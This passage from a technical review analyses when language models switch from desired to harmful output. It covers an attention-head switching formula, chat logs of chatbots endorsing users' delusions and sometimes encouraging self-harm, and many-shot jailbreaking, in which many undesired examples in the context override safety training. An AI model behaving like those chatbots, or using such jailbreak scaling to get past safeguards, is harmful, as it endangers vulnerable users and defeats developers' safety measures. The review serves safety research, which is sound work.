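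Experiments on tone have measured the quality of answers, not switching points. Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, gave GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout very polite, neutral and very rude versions of multiple-choice questions. Rudeness lowered accuracy for the GPT and Llama models on some humanities tasks, but the effect mostly lost statistical significance when the tasks were pooled. The instructions allowed only a single letter as the answer, so the models could not switch partway through a reply. Kumar (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, found larger effects in 22,500 prompt-response pairs. Polite prompts raised average response quality by up to 11%, depending on the language and the model. The quality score combined eight factors, including readability and conciseness, so it could change even when the harmfulness of the answers did not.

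Tone could still matter by changing the length of the reply. Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, tested seven tones on 570 questions with four OpenAI and Google models. Accuracy varied by less than three percentage points in each model, but length varied much more. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite averaged 1,222 tokens after the neutral opening and 2,195 after the polite one. If n\* is the same in both cases, the longer reply is more likely to reach it. But tone may not have caused the difference in length, because the neutral opening asked for "the single letter" of the correct option and the rude one told the model not to add extra text.

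### From one head to many layers

The August paper gave only a rough argument for why the one-head picture might hold in a model with dozens of layers. In a simulated 10-layer system, A, B and D moved closer together while C moved away, so by the last layer the competition resembled the simple example. Johnson and Huo inferred that very large models would be especially likely to amplify switching.

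In July 2026, Huo and Johnson replaced that argument with a calculation for any number of layers. They keep attention and the step that adds each layer's result to the residual stream, and drop most of the rest. Position 1 holds the prompt A, and each later position starts as B. Since every layer only mixes and adds these vectors, the residual stream at any position is always some amount of A plus some amount of B. If s is the share that comes from the prompt, the direction of the vector is that of

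r = sA + (1 − s)B.

The sign of x = r·(D − B) determines the next output. If x is negative, the next output is B, and if it is positive, the next output is D. The boundary is x = 0, which is where the prompt's share equals

s = [B·(D − B)] / [(A − B)·(B − D)].

For the vectors in the worked example, the threshold is 0.08 / 0.19, or 0.42. The output stays desired as long as more than 42% of the last position's vector comes from the prompt. As the reply grows, later positions contain more B and less of the prompt, and the output switches when the prompt's share falls below this threshold. The number of layers doesn't appear in the threshold and matters only because it changes how much of the prompt remains in the vector.

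Earlier positions usually contain more of the prompt, so drawing on them tends to raise the prompt's share at each layer, which delays the switch. Applying Huo and Johnson's calculation to the example, at the position just after the first desired unit, gives:

| Layer | Attention to the prompt | Attention entropy | Prompt's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
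| 3 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 4 | below 0.001 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

The share starts at 0.21, half its one-head value of 0.42, because the layer adds the position's own vector, which is pure B, to the result of attention. It then rises and levels off at 0.35. This is below the threshold, so in this example n\* remains 1 at any depth.

Attention entropy measures how evenly a position spreads its attention. If H_k is the weight on position k, then for a position that can draw on q positions,

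S = −Σ H_k log H_k / log q.

S is 0 when all the attention goes to one position and 1 when every position gets the same amount. Huo and Johnson call S the disorder of attention. A given context always produces the same weights, so "disorder" here does not mean randomness.

Low entropy stops x from moving. In the simplified model nothing limits the length of the vectors, so they roughly double with every layer. Their dot products grow even faster, so each position soon attends almost entirely to itself. Later layers then add more of what is already there. In one of Huo and Johnson's calculations with up to 20 layers, the switching point settled after about five.

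At the other extreme, attention is spread evenly over all positions, so each layer brings in more of the prompt and the prompt's share keeps rising towards one. If the prompt favours B, adding layers delays the switch without limit. Entropy therefore affects how far and how fast the model's state moves, while the vectors determine which side of the boundary is desired. When entropy is low, the state can settle on either side, so low entropy alone is not a warning sign.

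The August paper suggests that more layers make switching more likely, while the July paper suggests that they delay it until the effect levels off. Neither calculation includes the training that sets a real model's weights, so we can't tell from the theory whether larger models switch sooner.

### What is exact and what is approximate

A real transformer layer has more parts than Huo and Johnson's simplified model. It has several attention heads and a feed-forward layer, a small network that processes each position separately. The model normalises each vector (rescales it to a standard size) before passing it to the heads or the feed-forward layer. The heads also apply matrices learned in training, and the model must represent the order of the tokens.

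Johnson and Huo describe the one-head formula as exact or essentially exact, which is true of the idealised head once it is producing desired output. But when the head produces its first unit, the reply doesn't yet contain any B, so the attention weights come from the last unit of the prompt and differ from those in the formula. This can change the predicted switch point in narrow cases. With ACCA and C = (0.2, 0.227), for example, the formula's numerator is slightly negative, which suggests an immediate switch, but computing the output step by step gives one desired unit first.

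The July boundary is also exact within its simplified model, but it gives n\* only indirectly, because it requires calculating the prompt's share layer by layer. The counting conventions can also differ by one. Huo and Johnson compare an estimate of 3.08 with an observed run of three desired units, whereas the rounding rule in the February 2026 paper would round 3.08 up to 4. Johnson and Huo treat errors of one unit in either direction as within the expected accuracy.

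Applying the one-head formula to a trained model requires two large approximations. The first treats the entire network as a single effective head, taking the vectors from the second-to-last layer and using the formula in place of the last layer. The second replaces individual tokens with averages over phrases or sentences. In the *Fusion-fission* paper, Johnson and Huo average over all positions in the conversation to get the context vector, while a model predicts its next token from the last position alone. In the PNAS Nexus paper, they call the picture "extremely simplified" and compare it to a paper plane.

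The omitted parts could change the result in different ways:

- **Learned matrices.** A trained head doesn't compare two vectors directly. Huo and Johnson (2025), in *Capturing AI's Attention*, write the comparison of vectors S_j and S_i as S_j W S_i, where W is a product of two learned matrices, and a third matrix transforms the result. The worked examples set all of these to the identity matrix, which changes nothing. With learned matrices, B can match D better than itself even if the two have equal lengths. Bhattacharjee and Lee (2025), in *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention*, put GPT-2's own matrices into an earlier form of the theory, which did not yet include n\*.
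- **Position.** Huo and Johnson's 2025 paper adds a position vector to each token in a toy example with the words GOOD and EVIL. The output begins as GOOD and later switches to EVIL. Without position vectors the formula allows no delayed switch here, since GOOD·GOOD is 0.26 and GOOD·EVIL is 0.245. Position can therefore do more than shift the switch by a step or two.
- **Normalisation.** Rescaling prevents the growth in vector length that stops the movement of x in the July calculation. Huo and Johnson argue that learned weights and feed-forward layers produce the same effect in GPT-2. Normalisation doesn't rule out delayed switches, because the vectors that score possible outputs can still differ in length.
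- **Feed-forward layers.** These are nonlinear, so the residual stream no longer has to be a mixture of A and B. They can change which words appear, move the switch or turn a permanent switch into a cycle.

Johnson and Huo restored most of these parts in a small simulated layer with ten heads. With attention alone, the layer switched at step 4. Adding the old vector back to the result moved the switch up to step 2, and normalisation largely cancelled this effect. With the complete layer, all 50 random versions switched, 40 of them at step 5, and the average was 5.1. They conclude that the other parts are roughly neutral.

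The simulation shows only that a switch already present in the formula's dot products survives normalisation and a random feed-forward layer. Its query, key and value matrices selected parts of each vector, with a little noise added, and its output matrix was close to the identity, so the simulated layer began with almost the same dot products as the formula. A trained model's matrices can be very different.

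## How well the attention formula predicts real models and conversations

The attention formula treats a whole network as a single attention head, so only experiments can show whether it works in trained models. Johnson and Huo first tested it on six small models: OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-2-medium, EleutherAI's Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, and Meta's OPT-125m and OPT-350m. In the *Fusion-fission* paper they added the much larger Pythia-12B. None of the seven was trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests.

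### Forecasting immediate and delayed switches

Johnson and Huo make each forecast in four steps:

1. They calculate B and D from six phrases per class, using the second-to-last layer.
2. The model adds one token to the question by greedy decoding.
3. They run the lengthened text through the model and average its vectors at the same layer.
4. If this average has at least as large a dot product with D as with B, they forecast an immediate switch. Otherwise they use the formula to calculate n\*.

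The model then generates up to 300 more tokens. The observed switch is the first step at which the average vector of the text so far has a dot product with D at least as large as its dot product with B. A forecast counts as correct if it gives the right timing class (immediate or delayed), even if the exact number is wrong.

The scored questions were "Is the Earth flat?", "Are vaccines dangerous?" and "Is it fun to hurt people?". "What is the capital of France?" served as a control.

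| Forecast | Models | Correct timing class |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Six, 124M–410M parameters | 16 of 18 |
| Always "immediate" | Six, 124M–410M parameters | 13 of 18 |
| Formula | Seven, 124M–12B parameters | 19 of 21 |

Coin tosses would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of getting at least 19 of 21 forecasts right, but they are too easy to beat because most of the switches were immediate. A method that is right 72% of the time, like always guessing an immediate switch, would get at least 16 of 18 right about 9% of the time. Even this calculation assumes that the 18 cases are independent, although they are three questions put to related models. Huo and Johnson list class imbalance and dependence between cases among their caveats.

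The forecast and the observation also depend on the same comparison. When the vector from step 3 favours D, that comparison makes both the forecast switch and the observed switch immediate. As the method is written, errors can occur only when the vector favours B. Only about five of the 18 cases therefore test the formula's own contribution, which is to predict the number of desired units before a delayed switch.

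A better check is to read what the models wrote. Johnson and Huo had Claude classify 704 sentences as desired or undesired, and their own labels matched Claude's on every one. In 16 of the 18 cases, the sentence labels matched the vectors on whether the output contained anything undesired. This result is separate from the 16 correct timing forecasts. However, the undesired class includes off-topic and degenerate text, and small models often repeat themselves under greedy decoding. Many outputs would therefore probably have contained an "undesired" sentence whatever the question was.

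The forecasts also depend on the choice of phrases. When Johnson and Huo resampled the six phrases in each class 200 times, the interval for the difference between the two dot products included zero for many pairs of model and question. Slightly different phrases could have reversed some of those forecasts. Johnson and Huo rely instead on agreement between models, since all six leaned towards D on the Earth and vaccine questions. But all six used the same phrases, so the wording could have biased all six results in the same direction.

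There is some evidence against that explanation. A second program with different phrases gave the same direction, and larger sets of phrases did not change it. Vectors from the first layer gave wrong predictions, so the forecasts seem to depend on something the model computes in later layers, not just on the words in the phrases.

### Why negation causes errors

Both mismatches between the vectors and the sentences involved negation. "The Earth is not flat" is a desired answer, but it shares most of its words with "The Earth is flat". Averaging over all token positions gives "not" little weight, so the vector for the correct sentence is close to D.

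This is a serious weakness for a safety method, because good answers to loaded questions often deny something. An answer that explains why vaccines do not cause autism has to mention both vaccines and autism, so the formula could classify a correct answer as undesired. It could also make the opposite mistake and treat "The Earth is not round" as a desired answer. None of the 18 cases had this error, but three questions are too few to rule it out.

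Adding negated sentences to the desired phrases might not help, because it would move B towards D and leave a smaller difference to measure.

### Evidence from inside the models

The simulated transformer block from the previous section switched only about one step later than attention alone. But it began with almost the same dot products as the formula, so experiments on trained models are more informative.

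Huo and Johnson removed parts from a trained GPT-2 and found that the full model, a version without feed-forward layers and a version with only attention all switched to repeated output. In another experiment, with 360 prompts, they stopped tokens from drawing on one another at a single layer and let the model write 60 tokens. This changed the output most in layers where attention was widely spread, often reducing it to a single repeated token. Attention clearly affects how GPT-2 gets stuck repeating itself, but neither experiment measured a change from true to false output or from safe to harmful output.

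For Pythia-12B, Johnson and Huo followed the difference between the two dot products,

x = C·(D − B),

through all 36 layers, where C is the average vector of the question. For "Is the Earth flat?", x was slightly negative in the first few layers, which favours the desired answer. It turned positive at about the third layer and grew to 405 times its early size by the end. The three contested questions grew by factors of 327 to 405, and the question about the capital of France by a factor of 25.

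The factors are large partly because x starts close to zero, and dividing by a very small number gives a large ratio. Vectors in the residual stream can also get longer from layer to layer. If C and D − B each became 20 times longer without changing direction, x would grow 400-fold. x grew much less for the control, which suggests that length is not the whole explanation, but the control is a single question with its own set of phrases.

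The experiment shows that the model builds the contrast between the two answers in its later layers, which almost any account of how a network arrives at an answer would predict. The experiment does not show that x can forecast how many acceptable sentences will come before a bad one.

Johnson and Huo also compared D − B in Pythia-12B with a "refusal direction", a vector that other researchers use to control whether a model refuses harmful requests. The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Here it was 0.04 for the factual control and between 0.38 and 0.65 for the contested questions, so the two directions partly overlap on the contested questions.

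### What temperature changes

Johnson and Huo argue that, once the rest of the network is included, x follows a noisy map:

x(n+1) = x(n) + λx(n)(1 − ρx(n)) + noise.

Here λ is the push towards D, ρ limits its growth, and the noise increases with the sampling temperature. Such maps can move between stable, alternating and irregular behaviour, and a little more noise can make the output more regular for a while.

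To look for this, they asked Pythia-12B and Llama-3.1-70B about the flat Earth at temperatures up to 1.1 and classified the patterns in which sentences recurred. Pythia-12B went from frozen repetition through intermittent and complex patterns to noise. In Llama, frozen repetition appeared at temperatures of 0.3 to 0.4, with less regular output below and above that range. That fits the map, but the classification is not based on meaning, so it counts a model as frozen whether it keeps repeating "The Earth is round" or "The Earth is flat".

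A larger study from August 2026, *Temperature-driven inversion and nonlinear dynamics in ChatGPT-like AIs* (Johnson, Huo and Li, 2026), analysed 12,000 continuations from 11 models: four versions of GPT-2, six of Pythia, and Llama-3.1-70B. In every model, repetitive patterns dominated at low temperatures and irregular ones at high temperatures, and the two were equally common at a temperature between 0.43 and 0.56.

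Llama's internal state also has a direction that tracks repetition. In 140 test runs, the average position along this direction had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the amount of repetition, or 0.57 after controlling for temperature. At a temperature of 1, the strongest push along this direction raised the share of repeated four-word sequences by about 26 percentage points, with an interval of 10 to 43.

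This is a causal test on a much larger model than GPT-2. But Johnson and colleagues derived the direction from repetitive and non-repetitive runs, not from desired and undesired phrases, and they did not predict n\*. The result therefore supports their broader view that a single internal coordinate can organise a model's output over time, but it does not support the attention formula.

### Conversations from people who reported harm

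The evidence from real conversations comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026), in which researchers at Stanford and other universities analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. About 81% of the conversations were with GPT-4o. Many participants came to believe that the chatbot was sentient or that they had made a great scientific discovery. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so the data cannot be used to estimate how common delusional conversations are.

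They used a Gemini model to label every message using 28 codes, such as whether the chatbot endorsed a delusion or claimed to have feelings. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 10%.

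Johnson and Huo used these labels to predict whether each of 207,443 chatbot messages would be undesired. They report odds ratios, which give the factor by which the odds of an undesired message change with each predictor:

| Predictor | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of earlier content that was undesired | 4.73 | 3.48–6.42 |
| Last user message was undesired | 2.70 | 1.75–4.18 |
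| Length of the conversation so far | 1.04 | 0.92–1.17 |

They argue that only their account fits this order. If the model just got worse as conversations grew longer, length should matter. If it reacted only to the last user message, that message should matter most. If conversations just stayed on one topic, the earlier share and the last user message should matter about equally.

The odds ratios are hard to compare because their sizes depend on the predictors' units, which the paper's main text doesn't give. The last user message is either undesired or not, whereas a share can take any value from 0% to 100%. If 4.73 is the effect of going from 0% to 100%, an increase of ten percentage points multiplies the odds by only 1.17. An undesired last user message would then have a far larger effect than most realistic changes in the earlier share, and the order of the odds ratios would be weak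 evidence about which account is right.

The argument against topics also fails. Suppose half of the conversations are spiritual role-play, in which 60% of the chatbot's messages are undesired, and half are homework help, in which 5% are, and that these rates stay the same whatever the chatbot has already written. The share of earlier messages that were undesired will still be an excellent predictor, because it shows which kind of conversation this is, and the odds of an undesired message are about 28 times higher in the role-play. The last user message will be a weaker predictor because it is only one message, and length will predict nothing. The predictors therefore rank in the order that Johnson and Huo found, even without any build-up of undesired content.

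Johnson and Huo's regression groups the data by participant, which accounts for similarities among one person's messages but does not remove differences between that person's conversations. Comparing messages within the same conversation would be more informative, and they did one such test. They shuffled the labels within each conversation 100 times, keeping the order of user and chatbot turns. The correlation between consecutive chatbot messages was 0.09 in the real data and averaged −0.07 in the shuffled data, and no shuffle came close to the real value.

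The shuffling test rules out my constant-rate example as a complete explanation, because undesired messages really do cluster in time.

They would also cluster if a user moved from homework to mysticism for 20 messages and then back, so the test supports persistence but doesn't show what causes it.

The labelling may make undesired output look more persistent than it is, because the Gemini model saw the three preceding messages when it labelled each one, and an undesired message could influence the label of the next. Its agreement with human labels was moderate, with a kappa of 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Nobody measured GPT-4o's internal state in these conversations, so there are no B and D vectors to put into the formula. Johnson and Huo acknowledge that the regression tests a behavioural consequence of their theory, not the geometry behind it.

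Another explanation is that the user and the chatbot influence each other. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) fitted a model of this influence to the same collection, and the model matched the data much better than a version in which the chatbot had no effect on the user. If a chatbot strengthens a user's belief and the user then writes more about it, earlier undesired content will predict later undesired content partly through the user. The attention formula has no term for changes in the user's beliefs.

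### Which predictions came before the data

Johnson and Huo say they posted their predictions in April 2025, eleven months before the Stanford collection appeared. The April paper covers one attention head producing one response. It clearly predicts that bad output persists after the switch, but it does not discuss conversations, user turns or the effect of length.

Some of the other predictions follow partly from the formula. Undesired words in the prompt lower n\*, so more undesired content should make the switch happen earlier. But the formula adds up the words without regard to their order, so the latest user message has no special role. Length also matters in the formula, because each desired word in the prompt brings a delayed switch one step closer. The theory offers one reason to expect the share to matter more than length, because doubling every part of a conversation leaves the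 favoured next output unchanged, although it also doubles n\*.

The February 2026 paper, dated three weeks before the collection's release, says that injected content pointing towards D makes the switch happen earlier. But the specific comparison of earlier share, last user message and length appeared only in the *Fusion-fission* paper, after the data were public, so it is better to treat that comparison as an explanation of known data than as a successful forecast.

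### The chatbot studies

Johnson and Huo also cite two studies by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit. For *Fake Friend* (2025), the center's researchers sent each of 60 high-risk prompts to ChatGPT-4o 20 times. Of the 1,200 responses, 53% contained harmful content. The rates were 44% for self-harm, 50% for substance abuse and 66% for eating disorders.

*Killer Apps* (2026), which includes the DeepSeek rifle case, tested ten chatbots with fictional users who were planning violence and whose requests became more explicit over four stages. Across 720 responses, the share that were harmful ranged from 31% for Claude to 100% for Perplexity. Claude also discouraged the user in 76% of its responses.

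These results are consistent with the formula, since different subjects would have different B and D vectors and each more explicit request would add content that points towards D. But the studies do not test the formula, because Johnson and Huo matched its terms to the results afterwards and had no access to the chatbots' internal states. Any theory in which chatbots comply with some harmful requests and refuse others could fit the same figures.

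Johnson and Huo ran eight case-study prompts from *Fake Friend* through Pythia-12B, and the vectors favoured D in all eight. However, Pythia-12B is a different model from ChatGPT-4o, and always predicting harm would also have been right all eight times. Adding a matching set of prompts that ChatGPT-4o had answered safely would make this a real test.

### Adding context to newer models

The formula's most useful prediction is that injected text can move the switching point. Johnson and Huo showed this in sample conversations with GPT-2 and in the simplified attention head. Other researchers have since varied the context of much newer models in controlled experiments, but they were not testing the formula.

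In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed parts of the Stanford conversations to 2026 models. Each model received the real conversation up to and including a user message and wrote the next reply. Its reply never became part of a later prompt, so every model answered the same messages in the same context. The main experiment used excerpts of up to 20 messages, chosen because they contained the behaviour in question.

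| Source of the reply | Endorsed a delusion | Misrepresented its sentience | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | 85.4% | 81.1% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, replayed | 36.7% | 45.4% | 30.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 37.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 37.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 70.0% |

GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed a delusion, even when the conversation was full of earlier chatbot messages that did. Undesired text in the context therefore does not force a model to continue in the same way. The formula is consistent with this result if training has changed the model's B and D vectors, but it could not have been used to predict the difference between GPT-5.4 and Grok without measurements of those vectors.

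Moore and colleagues then added up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversations. With 350 extra messages, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. Only long conversations have that many earlier messages, so the two figures are not based on exactly the same excerpts.

They also separated the effect of conversation length from that of earlier undesired content. With the share of the earlier conversation that showed the same behaviour held constant, every 100 extra messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and relationship behaviour, such as declaring love, by about 6. Extra messages had no clear effect on sycophancy or on helping the user cause harm.

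This result does not fit well with Johnson and Huo's finding that length has no effect, which they used to rule out rival explanations. The two results come from different models and statistical methods, so they don't directly contradict each other. The extra messages may also have pointed towards D in ways that the control for a single behaviour missed. Length could still be a cause in newer models.

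In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) varied the content of the context instead of its length. They simulated 16-turn conversations with increasingly distressed users, who held a delusional belief in one version but not in the other. Without the belief, each of the six models confirmed delusions in fewer than 6% of turns. With it, the rate stayed below 5% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but reached 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and 53–61% for three smaller open models.

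This is good evidence that what a user adds to the context can cause undesired output, and that the effect depends heavily on the model. It is less controlled than a replay, because the simulated user responds to the chatbot, so the two versions can also differ in other ways. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) raises the same concern about an earlier study with an adaptive script.

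Context can also have the opposite effect. In the simulated conversations in *AI Psychosis* (2026), delusional language grew much less when the chatbot's replies took into account a score of how delusional the user's current language was.

None of these experiments measured B and D or compared an observed switching point with a calculated one. A direct test would calculate from the vectors of equal-length passages how far each should move n\*, then inject them into the same conversation with a safety-trained open model. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Nobody seems to have independently replicated the n\* forecasts either, since Bhattacharjee and Lee examined only an earlier form of the theory in GPT-2.

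## How examples in the context add up to a switch

The attention formula uses vectors inside the model to forecast a switch. The other main account fits a curve to the probability that the model will continue a behaviour, given the number of examples of it in the context, and requires no access to the model's internals. N\*, the number of examples at which undesired answers become as likely as desired ones, is a point on such a curve.

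### Why a model continues the pattern

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its context, without any change to its parameters. If a prompt lists English words with their French translations and ends with another English word, the model will usually supply its French translation. Researchers call this in-context learning.

Examples in the context can also produce behaviour that developers have tried to train out. If a transcript shows an assistant insulting its user twenty times, the most plausible next reply is another insult. Safety training makes a polite reply more likely, but each insulting example reduces that likelihood. Anthropic's summary *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) treats this as a special case of in-context learning.

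The main evidence for that view is that harmless tasks follow the same kind of curve. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested the base model behind Claude 2.0 on six ordinary question sets, including trivia and logic problems. Its predictions improved with the number of examples in the same way that undesired behaviour becomes more likely. If one mechanism produces both, a developer who weakens it to prevent switches may also make the model worse at learning useful tasks.

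### The many-shot power law

Anil and colleagues tested five models from 2023, namely Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. They filled the context with invented exchanges in which an assistant behaved badly, then added a new question. Some were requests for harmful help, some were yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, and some were harmless questions that the model could answer with an insult. On Claude 2.0, five examples had almost no effect, while 256 worked consistently. For the yes-or-no questions, about 128 examples were enough to make all five models adopt the undesired behaviour.

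To see what happens between 5 and 256, Anil and colleagues used log-probability scoring. They averaged −ln P over many questions, where P is the probability of a fixed undesired answer. This negative log-probability is 6.9 when the answer has a probability of 0.1%, 0.69 at 50% and 0 at 100%. It fell along the curve

average of −ln P = C n^(−α) + K,

where n is the number of examples. C sets the starting height, α sets how fast the curve falls, and K is a floor that the curve approaches but never reaches.

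If K is zero, the curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The line's height, called the intercept, depends on C, and its steepness, called the slope, equals α. Strictly, the intercept is the value at one example, because the formula is infinite at n = 0, although Anil and colleagues describe it as the likelihood of undesired output with no examples. They also fitted a variant, C(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, that is finite at n = 0.

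Suppose K = 0, C = 10 and α = 0.5, and the question has a yes-or-no answer. The undesired answer then has a probability of 0.005% after one example, 1.1% after 5 and 54% after 256. A smooth curve can therefore look like no effect at 5 examples and a strong effect at 256.

Solving for n gives the number of examples needed to bring −ln P down to a level L:

n = (C/L)^(1/α).

| C | α | Examples until 1 answer in 1,000 is undesired | Examples until even odds (N\*) |
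|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 2 | 208 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 8 | 833 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 4 | 43,000 |

With α = 0.5, doubling C quadruples N\*, the number of examples needed. Halving the slope instead squares N\*, raising it from 208 to about 43,000. The slope matters far less to a developer who can accept only one undesired answer in a thousand, because the model passes that limit after a handful of examples in all three cases.

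The law describes an average, so the model may switch much earlier on some questions than on others. It also doesn't give N\* directly for long answers. In the insult tests, −ln P was above 100 because any particular wording of a long reply is extremely unlikely, even from a model that always insults its user. The curve shows that insults are becoming more likely, but someone still has to sample replies to find out when they become common.

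Anil and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the power law. In a toy model, a single attention head spreads its attention evenly over n examples, so its output is the average of n vectors. As n grows, this average approaches a fixed vector that represents the behaviour shown. The random errors in the average mostly cancel, and their remaining effect on the probability shrinks in proportion to 1/n, a power law with an exponent of 1. But this argument gives the same exponent for every model, so it can't explain why the measured slopes differ.

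### What training changes

Anil and colleagues measured the curve at several stages of Claude 2.0's training. Supervised training, in which the model imitates good replies, and reinforcement learning, which rewards them, both raised the intercept but hardly changed the slope. They then trained the model on prompts that contained up to ten undesired examples followed by a harmless reply, and tested it with up to 30 examples. The intercept rose again and the slope stayed about the same. Reinforcement learning with similar prompts on a smaller version of Claude 2.0 gave the same result, and the floor K also changed little.

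A higher intercept makes a model look much safer in short tests. In the numerical example, doubling C lowers the probability of the undesired answer after one example from 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 485 million, but quadrupling the number of examples in the context cancels the improvement. Anthropic wrote that fine-tuning "merely delayed" the harmful output. The company had more success with methods that classify or modify the prompt before the model reads it.

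A delay can be enough if it moves the switching point beyond the longest context the model accepts. But context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 to a million or more in some models a year later. With α = 0.5, room for 250 times as many examples cancels a 16-fold increase in C. Anil and colleagues also found that combining the examples with another known way around safety training could lower the intercept, which cancels some of the delay without a longer context.

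To prevent a switch at any context length, training would have to bring the slope close to zero or raise the floor. For a yes-or-no question, a floor of K = 1 would keep the probability of the undesired answer below 37%, no matter how many examples the context contained.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, did flatten the slope by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 conversations. (Panickssery also co-wrote the 2024 paper.) Some conversations contained many undesired examples followed by an appropriate reply, and others were ordinary conversations or number puzzles meant to preserve in-context learning.

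On the insult test, fine-tuning changed the slope from −0.013 to 0.001, which is practically flat. A negative slope means that more examples make insults more likely. With 48 examples in the context, two AI judges rated 3–4% of the original model's replies as appropriate, compared with 97–100% of the fine-tuned model's. The fine-tuned model learned a harmless task from examples as well as the original did, and it refused fewer harmless requests. However, the judges preferred the original model's style in ordinary conversations.

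Ackerman and Panickssery think their result differs from Anil and colleagues' partly because they varied the labels that mark who is speaking in the examples. The number of examples used in training and testing may matter as much. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on prompts with up to 49 or 65 examples, depending on the dataset, and tested with no more than 48, while Anil and colleagues trained with up to 10 and tested with up to 30. The flat slope may therefore hold only for the prompt lengths the model saw in training.

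On one set of harmful questions, the slope also remained clearly negative after fine-tuning. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the model would start giving harmful answers to these questions at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They consider this out of reach because they put the model's context window at 8,192 tokens, but Llama 3.1 models accept up to 128,000. The experiment shows that training can change the slope in a small model, but not that it removes the switch.

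### Larger models and more varied examples

In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had steeper slopes and needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of undesired output. Anil and colleagues attribute this to larger models being better at in-context learning in general. The pattern depends on the task, however. In an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, size changed only the height of the curve, not its exponent, on sets of factual questions and maths problems, but this was not true of the psychopathy questions.

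The examples don't have to be about the same subject as the final question if they are varied. When Anil and colleagues asked Claude 2.0 for help with deception, examples drawn only from discriminatory content had no effect, but a mix of examples from every harmful category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. This may be because varied examples suggest an assistant that will answer anything, rather than one that complies on a single topic.

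This result may not hold for other models. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, found no consistent advantage from varied topics in Llama and Qwen models. The rate of harmful answers depended more on the length of the context than on the number of examples, and it did not rise steadily. They counted harmful answers instead of measuring log-probabilities and took their examples from public datasets, so the two sets of results are hard to compare. But if length has its own effect, a curve based only on the number of examples does not account for it.

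### Examples as evidence about which behaviour to continue

A power law describes the curve without explaining what its parameters represent in the model. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derive a different curve from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities in the light of evidence. They assume that the model weighs up several behaviours that the text might be showing. Each example makes the behaviours that fit it more probable and the others less so. With one undesired behaviour D and one desired behaviour B, the probability that the next answer is undesired after n undesired examples is

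p(n) = [ρ_D P_D^(kn+1) + ρ_B P_B^(kn+1)] / [ρ_D P_D^(kn) + ρ_B P_B^(kn)].

- **ρ_D and ρ_B** are the priors, the probabilities of the two behaviours before any examples.
- **P_D and P_B** are the per-example probabilities, which give the chance of an undesired answer under each behaviour.
- **k** is the learning efficiency, or how much of a full update the model makes for each example. (Arora and colleagues write it as K, but it has nothing to do with the floor in the power law.)

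The log-odds that the text is showing D instead of B are

ln(ρ_D/ρ_B) + k n ln(P_D/P_B).

They start at a level set by the priors and rise by the same amount with every example. As an illustration, let P_D be 0.99, P_B be 0.01 and k be 0.1. These are the probabilities of an undesired answer for two priors:

| Examples | Prior of D: 1 in 1,000 | Prior of D: 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
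| 5 | 2% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 2% |
| 15 | 50% | 10% |
| 20 | 90% | 50% |
| 25 | 98% | 90% |

Making the prior ten times smaller moves the whole curve five examples to the right, and both columns end up close to 99%. If training suppresses a behaviour only by lowering its prior, the model can still produce it, and enough examples will bring it back. To prevent that, training would have to lower P_D or make the examples less informative, for instance by reducing k. Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning may have made only the undesired examples less informative, since the model still learned from harmless ones.

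Under both the Bayesian law and the power law, training can delay a switch without removing it, but the size of the delay differs. Each tenfold cut in the prior adds a fixed number of examples to the switching point under the Bayesian law, while raising C in the power law multiplies the switching point. The amount of training needed to move the switching point from 20 examples to 2,000 would therefore be very different depending on which law was right.

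To test the role of training, Arora and colleagues trained small models with the GPT-2 architecture on artificial sequences from five random processes, then fine-tuned them to favour one. A little fine-tuning mainly changed the priors, while more of it also damaged what the models had learned about the other four processes. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before the unwanted processes stopped returning. Another method, direct preference optimization, trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. It changed more of what the models had learned, but the damage extended to the favoured process, and all the scaling laws fitted less well afterwards.

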